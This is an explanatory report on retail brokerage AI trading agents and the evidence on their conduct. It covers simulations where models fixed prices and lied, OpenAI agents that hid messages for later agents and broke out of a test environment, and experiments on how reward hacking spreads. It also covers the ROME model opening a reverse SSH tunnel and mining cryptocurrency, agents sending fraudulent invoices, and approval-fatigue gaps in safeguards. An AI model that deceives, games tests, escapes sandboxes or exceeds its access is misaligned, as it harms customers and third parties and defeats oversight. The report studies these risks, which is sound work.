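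In July's Arena games, models agreed to fix prices and then undercut each other. Сизов (2026) retells one episode in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that everyone sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for at least $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol promptly charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but promised not to report it, then cut its own price to $2.14. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement. The management answered every message with a form reply and never intervened. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

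Misconduct was not necessary for a high score, since Astra earned the most and never lied. Honesty may still reduce profits. Astra may have earned more because it is better at business, and better-behaved versions of Claude have tended to earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 made less money than its predecessors and, as far as the company could find, deceived nobody, although it did join some cartels.

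Conduct has also both improved and worsened between releases. Futurism reported in February that Opus 4.6 had fixed prices and steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers. Opus 4.8 largely stopped such tactics in May, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes their return in June. Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, which bears on whether agents given a profit goal accumulate power over time. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

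Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, both offered at Robinhood, behaved quite differently in these games, which matters for customers who switch models or whose broker switches for them. But a brokerage agent doesn't haggle with suppliers, so its opportunities to break rules would be more like trading on an inside tip or, if it can post online, talking up a stock it holds. The vending results show how models treat the people they deal with when profit is the only measure of success, but they don't measure how often models would commit market abuse.

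### Getting the task done

Agents also break rules when no money is at stake. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

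Axios also describes a far more serious case, which OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. The company's agents spent weeks exploiting its testing systems. They found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to share login details and methods of attack. Staff fixing a server problem unknowingly wiped the messages, but the agents set up another channel within two days. They eventually broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

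OpenAI then tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the public product's safeguards, and Astra never did. The company was testing its own models, but the difference is large.

OpenAI's agents spread methods of attack to one another through messages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Every agent was instructed not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if it could not finish the task properly.

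Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. This rose to 44% (30 of 68 agents) when one sentence was added saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, even though cheating was still banned. Among agents in teams that did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Seeing another agent succeed had a stronger effect. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record serves as both permission and instructions, because it contains working code for the cheat.

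Early warnings from an honest agent greatly reduced cheating. When the record contained one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

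These experiments all involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But trading agents can share notes in much the same way, which is how the selling rule spread in Fayaz and colleagues' experiment. A forbidden trade that the broker's checks had let through would look much like an accepted cheat in such notes.

### Staged tests and clear prohibitions

Most of this evidence comes from scenarios that researchers wrote, and some researchers doubt that it shows deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the model in the insider-trading test plays a character with an elaborate persona, and asks whether deceit within a role-play should count as deception.

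Shkolnikov illustrates the problem with a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and hide the fact, although nothing in it aims to deceive anyone. A biased coin would make this more frequent, so a high rate doesn't prove an intent to deceive. Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a model is also inclined to confess to a trade it never made. If it lies only when the lie protects a gain, it probably lies for the advantage. Even then, the role and the goal came from the prompt, so the experiment can't show that the model developed a deceptive aim of its own.

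That is a fair criticism of claims about models' motives, but it is less reassuring for someone with a brokerage account, because a customer's instruction also gives the model a role and a goal. If "you are my trader, make as much as you can" leads a model to play a dishonest trader, it will still place real orders in the customer's account.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects it is being watched may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may treat lying as a legitimate move in a game, like bluffing in poker. The models in the vending Arena knew that their competitors were AI models, which may have made the contest seem less real and lying more acceptable.

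An agent can still do harm when it believes a situation is artificial. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, while the Australian gym case was not a test.

A clear prohibition from the customer is nearly enough for some models. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 saw in 84 cases that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. But the same model invented price histories for its suppliers in the vending simulation. One likely reason for the difference is that Vaid's instructions named the forbidden act and offered an honest way to stop, while the vending instructions made the bank balance the only measure of success. An instruction such as "never trade on non-public information;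 if you receive any, stop and tell me" follows the pattern of Vaid's instructions.

Other models broke equally explicit rules. Every GPT-5.6 Luna agent that cheated had Vaid's ban on cheating in its instructions, and ethical instructions did little to restrain Onyame and colleagues' teams when survival was at stake. A perfect score in a small test also does not rule out failures. A model that cheated in 3.5% of such cases would still get through 84 of them without cheating about one time in twenty. And customers can forbid only what they think of. The man in Australia presumably never thought to tell his assistant not to cancel a stranger's booking.

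## Does an account plus an open-ended goal lead to loss of control?

The larger fear about trading agents is loss of control, meaning that nobody could correct, limit or shut down an agent when it acted against their wishes. The man whose assistant cancelled a stranger's gym booking could presumably still switch it off. But an agent that kept making money could spend the money on computing power, more accounts and people willing to help it, until nobody could stop it. People who worry about AI were discussing automated trading as a possible route to loss of control before brokers offered agents to ordinary customers.

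### The argument in five steps

1. Money helps with almost any goal, so an agent has a reason to want it whatever else it is trying to do.
2. An open-ended goal such as "make as much money as you can" never has enough, so the agent has no reason to stop.
3. Markets pay for results. Nobody reviews a trader's methods before the profit arrives, so a harmful method that works pays as well as a harmless one.
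4. Owners compete. Those who stop approving each trade and raise their agents' limits expect to earn more, and others follow them.
5. An agent can use its gains to buy computing power and human help, which make it harder to stop.

People do give agents open-ended goals. When hobbyists released the first open-source language-model agents in 2023, users began by assigning errands such as planning a holiday party. Within hours, someone had asked an agent to make them rich. Less than a day later, someone asked for what was best for humanity, and about three days after that, someone asked an agent to destroy humanity. The agents were too weak to make progress on any of these requests.

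The five steps are a financial version of a broader argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). In that argument, it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build very capable AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building ones that look good enough to use. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

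The brokerage version of Carlsmith's argument requires fewer assumptions. A single agent that its owner and broker cannot stop would count as a loss of control, even if it never threatened humanity. Carlsmith also has to argue that agents will end up with dangerous goals, but a brokerage customer can type one in.

### Why resources help with almost any goal

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the first step into mathematics. They divide the world into regions, each of which can be in various states. An agent spends resources to change those states, and its utility, the number that measures how well it has done, is a sum over the regions:

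U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest U. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

Suppose an agent cares only about producing translations, which cost $1 of computing each. It has $100 and can also access someone else's account, which holds $50. Taking that money would let it produce 150 translations instead of 100, so it takes the money, though it bears the owner no ill will. It would leave the account alone only if its utility function included a reason to.

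The general result is that an agent never does worse by gathering resources from a region it is indifferent to, provided it uses only resources that its main plan leaves idle and replaces what it uses. If the extra resources make a better plan possible, the agent does strictly better. In the same model, agents trade and cooperate only as long as this brings in more than taking things by force.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the mathematics easy and say their conclusions hold only as far as such simple models apply to reality. The agent in the model knows every feasible plan and always finds the best one, which no real trader can do. The model also leaves out chance, which matters for goals with an end point. An agent that is certain to reach such a goal gains nothing from more money, but market outcomes are uncertain, so a little extra money always makes success slightly more likely, even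 if the goal is modest.

### How the goal changes the size of a bet

The danger of telling an agent to "make as much money as you can" depends partly on how the agent interprets the instruction. Suppose an agent with $1,000 can bet ten times, with even odds each time of tripling its stake or losing it. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so this is a very good bet.

If the agent maximises its expected wealth, it stakes everything in every round, because each dollar it stakes returns $1.50 on average, while each dollar it holds back stays $1. It must then win all ten rounds to have anything left, which has a one in 1,024 chance of happening and would leave it with $59 million. This strategy averages about $57,700, more than any other, even though the agent is almost certain to end with nothing.

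The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, maximises the average rate of growth instead. If the agent stakes a fraction f of its money, a win multiplies the money by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average growth per round, measured in logarithms, is

½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

This is highest when 2/(1 + 2f) = 1/(1 − f), which gives f = ¼. The agent stakes a quarter of what it has each time.

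| Share staked each round | After a win | After a loss | $1,000 after five wins and five losses | Average over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Kelly) | × 1.5 | × 0.75 | $1,802 | $3,247 |
| 50% | × 2 | × 0.5 | $1,000 | $9,313 |
| 100% | × 3 | × 0 | $0 | $57,665 |

Even with a bet this favourable, someone who stakes half the money each time typically makes no gain. The instruction "as much as you can" fits every row of the table, depending on what the agent tries to maximise. The models in Elm Wealth's newspaper game bet far too much without any such instruction, so a model's own tendencies matter as well as the wording.

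A bounded goal changes the bet again. Suppose the owner tells the agent to turn the $1,000 into $1,500 and then stop. The agent can stake $250 and reach $1,500 if it wins. If it loses, it has $750 and can stake $375 for another chance at $1,500. This gives it a 75% chance of success within two rounds, and smaller stakes over more rounds would improve that chance. Once it has $1,500, it has no reason to bet again.

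A deadline can undo this. If the owner wants $3,000 after a single round, the agent can succeed only by staking everything. A target also doesn't limit the agent's methods, so an agent can reach $1,500 by fraud as well as by trading.

*An unethical optimization principle* mathematically models an AI choosing among strategies, a small share of which are unethical. An AI that simply takes whichever strategy offers the best return for its risk will, under fairly weak assumptions, choose an unethical one far more often than their small share would suggest. The exception is an AI whose objective gives enough weight to the risk of acting unethically. As the number of strategies grows, the probability of picking an unethical one approaches 1, except where extreme returns are common.

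Suppose 1% of strategies are unethical, returns follow a bell curve, and unethical strategies return one standard deviation more on average. The best of 1,000 strategies is then unethical about 15% of the time, and the best of a million about 48% of the time. Searching more strategies makes the problem worse, and software can do that easily. But this result assumes that unethical strategies earn more on average, which may not be true. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in Andon Labs' simulated vending business without ever lying.

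### Wanting money without robbing a bank

An agent with a mathematical reason to want resources may still not seize them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He thinks the power-seeking argument conflates three claims: that power would help agents reach many goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third would support the argument's conclusion, and it is much harder to establish.

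Thorstad raises five problems with the theorems, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's.

- Many of them prove something weaker than what the argument needs, or simply different from it.
- They describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons not to.
- They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, although designers choose goals with care.
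- Some of the threats they model may have an easy technical fix.
- Their agents have little or no morality, while existing models can already reproduce many human moral judgements.

All this applies fairly strongly to a brokerage account. The AI companies train their models to avoid theft and fraud. The brokers that launched agents in the first half of 2026 also made an easy technical fix by giving the agents no tool for withdrawing money.

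Part of the trading argument is still valid because it doesn't depend on the theorems covering all possible agents. It concerns one kind of agent with one goal, and in simulations some models have already lied and fixed prices in pursuit of that goal, despite their moral knowledge. Thorstad's point about degree is stronger. A model that lies to a supplier about the price of a soda has shown that it will act dishonestly for profit, but resisting shutdown would be far more extreme.

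### Trading is a slow way to get rich

Even an agent that sought power above all else might gain it only slowly by starting with a brokerage account. Warren Buffett's company gained roughly 20% a year over six decades. At that rate, $10,000 takes about 25 years to become $1 million. The average agentic account at Robinhood, which holds around $1,700, would take about 35 years.

An agent also has to beat skilled traders. Language models are too slow for high-frequency trading, although they could design the fast programs that do it. Over longer periods, an agent competes with professionals and their computers, and the contests so far have not shown that it can beat them. An agent with exceptional abilities could probably earn far more by starting a company and selling a product than by predicting share prices.

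Whatever the agent earns also belongs to the customer, whose name is on the account. The broker holds the assets, and either the customer or the broker can cut the agent off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a person supplies the accounts and computing, and can end everything by stopping the program or cancelling its login. A brokerage agent remains at this level even if it turns $1,700 into $1 million. At the second level, an agent holds its own money and covers its own costs. At the third, it can also copy itself to new servers faster than others can take the copies down, and at the fourth it also rewrites its own strategies and code.

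Leverage can make an account grow faster. With leverage of 5, a 20% annual return on the position becomes 100% a year before interest, which would turn $10,000 into more than $1 million in under seven years. But a single 20% fall in the position would wipe out the account, so few agents that tried this would last that long.

An agent can make more by managing other people's money than by trading its own, and this depends more on persuasion than on trading skill. An agent that earns 20% on its own $10,000 makes $2,000 a year, while one that persuades others to hand over $10 million and charges a 2% annual fee makes $200,000, even if it trades badly.

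Many accounts could also add up to a large sum. Agents at Robinhood already control more than $250 million, and a handful of models are behind most of the brokers' products. A 20% annual gain across those accounts would be $50 million. But the money would still belong to some 150,000 different people, and thousands of copies of a model would have to work towards a shared goal before the money gave any one of them power. Separate copies have converged on the same trades and picked up each other's bad habits, but neither involves pooling money.

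Fraud can make money faster than any of these. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". After email providers blocked the agent running on Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe. It billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. If they had all paid, the agent would have made 41 times its starting money in the three-day test, a gain that takes 20 years at 20% a year. Nobody lost anything, because the company cancelled the invoices at once.

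The main weakness of the objection about ownership is that an agent doesn't need to own the money if its owner wants to keep it running. Someone whose agent has doubled their savings has a reason to pay for a better model, add money and ignore a few odd trades. That owner can still switch the agent off, so nobody has lost control in the strict sense, but being able to switch it off doesn't protect anyone if the owner doesn't want to do it.

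### Does rivalry remove the human?

The fourth step is a prediction that competition will push people out of the process. Evidence from retail brokers is mixed. Robinhood loosened its limits within months, which offers some support, but Interactive Brokers and Scalable Capital still required approvals in the autumn of 2026.

Evidence from professional firms suggests otherwise. FMSB (2026), a standards body for the wholesale financial markets, gathered practitioners' views on AI in trading. They reported that trading systems containing AI are not fully autonomous, and that people supervise them and can intervene. Firms mostly use AI in small parts of larger systems. These firms have the most to gain from speed and the most experience of the losses a runaway program can cause. Practitioners have a reason to make their own controls sound good, but their firms compete every day and have so far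 kept people in charge.

Rivalry might affect retail customers differently. A trading firm that removes supervision risks its own survival, but a customer with a small sum in a separate account may reasonably decide that the account isn't worth watching.

### The ROME incident

One case suggests that a model can seek resources even when nobody has asked it to make money. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model for long programming tasks. During training, ROME could run code and use tools in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else.

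During training, an AI model started probing the internal network and producing some traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's times with their own logs and found that the traffic matched episodes in which the model was using tools and running code, and that the model had started these actions itself.

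In the most striking case, the model opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a connection starts inside a protected network and lets someone outside reach back in, so a firewall that blocks incoming traffic doesn't stop it. The model also used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was part of its tasks or necessary to complete them. The team then built training examples of safe behaviour, including tasks with hidden temptations to break the rules.

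The researchers call the incidents "instrumental side effects", which suggests that the model was gathering resources for some purpose, but their account does not establish this. Coins would not have helped ROME pass its programming tests, and the researchers do not say how much it mined or where the coins went. The model may have been repeating something it learned from text about hacked servers, which criminals often use for mining. For the question of control, its reasons matter less than the fact that the team found out from a firewall, not from watching the model, and first guessed that the cause lay elsewhere.

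ROME needed only processors, the ability to run code and an outbound internet connection. It had no brokerage account and no instruction to get rich.

### Can an agent pay its own way?

Qu and colleagues give a simple condition for an agent to support itself. Over a day or a week, its expected revenue must be at least as large as its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

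One system reportedly runs for about a dollar an hour, or $8,760 for a year without a break. To cover that from a 20% annual return, an agent would need about $44,000. An agent that ran for only an hour a day would need about $1,800, which is close to the size of the average agentic account. These thresholds are falling because models are quickly getting cheaper to run. Earning any return dependably is harder than reaching the threshold.

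The most recent test with real money is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email, and the agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds.

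新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that all 15 businesses started by AI models lost money over 77 hours. They made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude Fable 5.2, and took in $698. Claude's ideas included a Santa-themed service and a same-day printer of funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503. Claude's businesses lost an average of $203 each. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and ranked first, with an average loss of $89, after concluding that doing nothing was the most profitable course. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to evidence. Many sound new businesses would also have lost money in their first 77 hours.

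Bottleneck Labs did not ban its seven agents from sending unsolicited messages. They sent 2,797 spam emails and also earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and wrote to them so insistently that one recipient complained in public. Together the agents ran up around $2,800 in model costs and $360 in other spending. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier run in which an agent took over a small iPhone app with orders to grow it as much as possible. After 24 hours and 1,129 tool calls, the app had gone from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue and a loss of $447.

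Nearly all of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents chose to "sleep" for most of the 72 hours, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. A true maximiser would not do that, and it would not give up as Astra did. The second step of the argument assumes that an agent with an open-ended goal keeps going, but today's models often stop. Future models may stop less often, because developers are working hard to make them more persistent.

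Agents have earned small amounts in other ways. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At a running cost of a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, it may already have covered its costs. In September 2026 a philosopher at Google DeepMind received an email from an agent, "about 12 days old", asking for paid work to cover its running costs. Bronsdon then commissioned an essay from an agent (*I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, 2026). Novelty may explain much of this income. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

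An independent agent would need not only to earn money but also to keep itself running on servers that nobody had set up for it. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the individual skills this would require with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. It found that the five models it tested could rent servers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy a model's files out of simple security set-ups. They struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. AISI did not consider them a credible threat at the time, but these skills were improving fast by its later trends report, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

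Some of this doesn't take much intelligence. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents servers, shares files from them and uses bitcoin to rent more. A person starts only the first server. The researchers tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market before any full launch on the real ones. In the simulations of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep going produced and traded things without any economic instructions. However, the designers had made energy scarce, so the agents had little choice.

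### Making agents cautious

If the trouble comes from agents that stake everything on a large prize, developers could train them to care less about large prizes. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Their ideal agent values each extra dollar less than the last, according to the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. With α at 0.01, the agent prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would still turn down a certain $5 for the same gamble.

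The purpose is to make rebellion a bad deal. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping human control and gaining unlimited wealth. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it puts the chance that they will really pay at 51%. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

An offer of $394, or about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year, is enough. An agent that maximised its expected wealth would require an offer of half the universe.

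Too much caution is a problem, because the agent then prefers stealing $10 with near certainty to a fair chance of $394. And no offer will work on an agent that is almost sure its rebellion would succeed, because it cannot be sure enough of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to make deals with less powerful systems first, partly to get help with the stronger ones.

The proposal works less well for a trading account. An agent with α at 0.01, offered the triple-or-nothing bet once, stakes (ln 2)/(3α), or about $23, whether it has $1,000 or $1 million. It would be harmless but nearly useless with a large account. Thornley and MacAskill also consider a much bolder agent, with α at 0.000001, which people could still buy off for $3.94 million. By the same formula, that agent would stake up to $231,000. If it has only $10,000, it stakes all of it, as an agent with no caution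 would. A setting that prevents a rebellion may therefore do nothing to protect a customer's savings.

The proposal concerns the agent's own resources, but the money in a brokerage account belongs to the customer. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested how far trained caution carries over. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four small open models to behave as if they had always had that character. The training used 960 open-ended situations and none of the multiple-choice gambles used in the tests.

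The training worked, but unevenly. The two Gemma models took on the character well, and their caution carried over strongly to decisions about computing time but only weakly to decisions about a user's money. The two Qwen models absorbed less of the character, but when the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, against 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down every gamble in a set of good ones. All four models also came to prefer quick rewards over later ones, which is a drawback in a system that manages savings.

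This kind of training is cheap and could supplement other protections. But the evidence so far covers only small models' choices in written scenarios, and none of these studies tested a risk-averse agent with a live account.

### What the account adds to internet access

Much of what these agents did required no brokerage account. ROME mined cryptocurrency with borrowed processors, and Qwen 3.8 sent invoices with an email address and a payment service. A brokerage account changes some of what an agent can do, but it differs a good deal from a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys the agent holds.

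| | Internet access only | Agentic account at a broker | Cryptocurrency wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | None | Whatever the customer deposits | Whatever someone sends |
| Identity check | The agent has to get past it | The customer has already passed it | None to hold coins |
| Borrowing to trade | Hardly possible | Where the broker allows it | On some exchanges |
| Paying for servers | Only if somebody else pays | Not without a way to withdraw | Yes, where sellers take cryptocurrency |
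| Who can freeze the money | Not applicable | The customer and the broker | Nobody on the network itself |

The most important thing an account gives an agent is a verified identity. UK AISI's RepliBench includes a task in which a model must fool an identity check with a fabricated document and a matching selfie, because passing such checks would be crucial for a rogue agent to use the ordinary financial system. Models found this hard in 2025. With an agentic account, the agent doesn't have to pass the check, because a real person has already done so and given the agent access.

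The same identity also makes the agent easy to stop, because the account has a named customer and a firm that can close it. Qu and colleagues regard accounts tied to a person as a choke point for this reason. They think that to become independent, an agent would need a cryptocurrency wallet, which no one can switch off at the network level, and computing providers that accept cryptocurrency, as some already do.

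The fifth step of the argument therefore fails as long as a broker's ban on withdrawals holds, because trading gains stay in the account and cannot pay for a server. But The Decoder reported that Robinhood also lets agents make credit card purchases, and an agent can pay for computing with a card. It can also pay if its owner moves the profits into a wallet every month and tells it to cover its own costs.

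## Safeguards: what limits an agent, and what the limits miss

A broker's ban on withdrawals works no matter how the model behaves, because an agent cannot use a tool that the broker doesn't offer. Few other safeguards are as dependable. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and an approval screen works only if the customer reads it. In general, controls further from the model depend less on its judgement, but they reflect less of what the customer wanted.

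### Instructions and the AI companies' rules

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the prompt, such as "never put more than a tenth of the account in one company". It is easy to add and can keep the agent from misunderstanding what the customer wants. But the model receives it as text, along with news articles, old notes and anything an attacker has planted. The customer can delete the sentence at any time, and the agent's software can lose it when condensing the notes.

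An instruction can also conflict with another setting, as happened with the trading-frequency slider in both of the DX Research Group's fleets. In the memecoin game, agents mostly followed the slider. Barton and colleagues found that agents on the lowest setting traded in only 3.95% of their turns even when their owners pressed them to trade, compared with 1.51% otherwise. In the later fleet, written instructions routinely overrode the slider, and agents traded far more often than the setting suggested, though an owner who turns a slider down probably regards it as a firm limit.

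AI companies also set their own rules. Anthropic's usage policy has bans that apply to everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses (those more likely to harm individuals), and guidelines for particular uses, including agents. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* puts financial uses in the high-risk group. These uses require safeguards such as human oversight and disclosure that AI is involved, but only if consumers see the model's output.

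It is unclear how this applies at Robinhood, where customers can let Anthropic's Opus 4.8 trade without approval. The service would comply if oversight only requires that the customer chose the strategy and can disconnect the agent, but not if a person must check each decision before it takes effect.

OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which contains the rules for ChatGPT's agent, forbids regulated activities unless the user follows the relevant laws. It also forbids automated decisions in sensitive fields without human involvement. FindLaw reports that OpenAI's October 2025 policy update required human review of "high-stakes" decisions on certain topics. A single $100 share purchase does not seem high-stakes, but an agent managing someone's savings may make hundreds of them.

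These rules give the companies grounds to cut off a customer who uses a model for fraud, and Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations. The rules do little about a foolish trade that doesn't violate them. The companies can also change the rules, and a customer with a connected agent can switch to a model from a company with looser ones.

### What the account limits

Robinhood's account controls are typical of what brokers offer. Roberts adds that customers of its hosted agents can limit how much an agent trades at a time.

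| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Trades with the customer's other money | A connected agent reading the customer's other accounts | The broker |
| Cap on each trade | One order with too many zeros | Many small orders | The customer |
| Approval of each order | Any mistake the customer notices | Mistakes the customer doesn't notice | The customer; at Interactive Brokers and Scalable Capital, only the broker |
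| Phone notification | Further trades, if the customer reacts | The trade it reports | The customer, in the phone's settings |
| Disconnect button | New orders | Orders already placed and positions already open | Not applicable; the customer has to press it |
| No tool for withdrawals | Theft by transfer | Losses from bad trades | The broker |

A separate account limits the loss to the deposit only if the agent can't borrow. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees testing hosted agents before their release warned that a margin account, which allows borrowing, could lose more than the initial investment. Customers' terms may differ.

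The separate account does not protect the customer's privacy either. Robinhood warns that data shared with an AI provider leaves the broker's security environment. If a connected agent can also post online, a planted instruction could cause it to reveal the customer's balances and order history without placing a trade.

A cap on the size of each trade doesn't limit the number of trades. Suppose a customer sets a cap of $100 and uses Robinhood's sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock after each 2% drop. The testing terms allowed automations to run as often as every minute. If the stock stays 2.5% down all afternoon and the agent doesn't record that it has already bought, it will buy again every minute. An account with $1,700, about the average, would run out of cash within 17 minutes, although no order exceeded the cap. A limit on total purchases per day would prevent this.

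The disconnect button is weaker than a kill switch, which also cancels open orders. Robinhood told its testers that pausing or disabling the agent would stop new instructions but would not cancel orders the broker had already received. For example, an agent might place a limit order to buy a stock at $35 while the stock trades at $40. If the customer disconnects the agent and the price falls to $35 a week later, the order can still go through unless it has expired or the customer has cancelled it. Any borrowed money or option contracts also stay in the account.

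Customers who connect to Robinhood through other software may be able to cut the connection in two places. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, a guide to one such product, describes a disconnect button in the product that also revokes access at Robinhood where Robinhood supports this.

All of this assumes that the customer is watching. Robinhood says in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also says that if something goes wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That can help settle a dispute, but it happens after the trade.

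The ban on withdrawals doesn't cover the virtual credit card that Robinhood offers for agents. The customer sets a spending limit that the agent cannot change, and can also require approval of each purchase. Since the card runs on credit, the agent can spend up to that limit regardless of the balance in the agentic account.

### When approval becomes routine

Approval can catch almost any kind of mistake, including one nobody foresaw, if the customer checks carefully. But people check less carefully as they get used to being asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners decide what to permit AI assistants to do. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study concludes that repeatedly clicking "allow" may reflect habit or tiredness, so a designer should not treat it as a request to stop asking.

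*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

Share orders are easier to understand than computer commands, since most customers know what buying ten shares of Ford means. The number of orders is a bigger problem. A customer who approves 20 orders every trading day sees about 5,000 a year. If one in a thousand is badly wrong, the customer has to spot five bad orders.

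According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it, for example by giving the reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A broker can reduce that danger by building the approval screen from the order itself instead of the model's description of it.

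Asking less often may also help. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that agents should ask a person only about actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to do this. The software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then approves those on a low-risk list and asks a person about the rest. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone could undo them.

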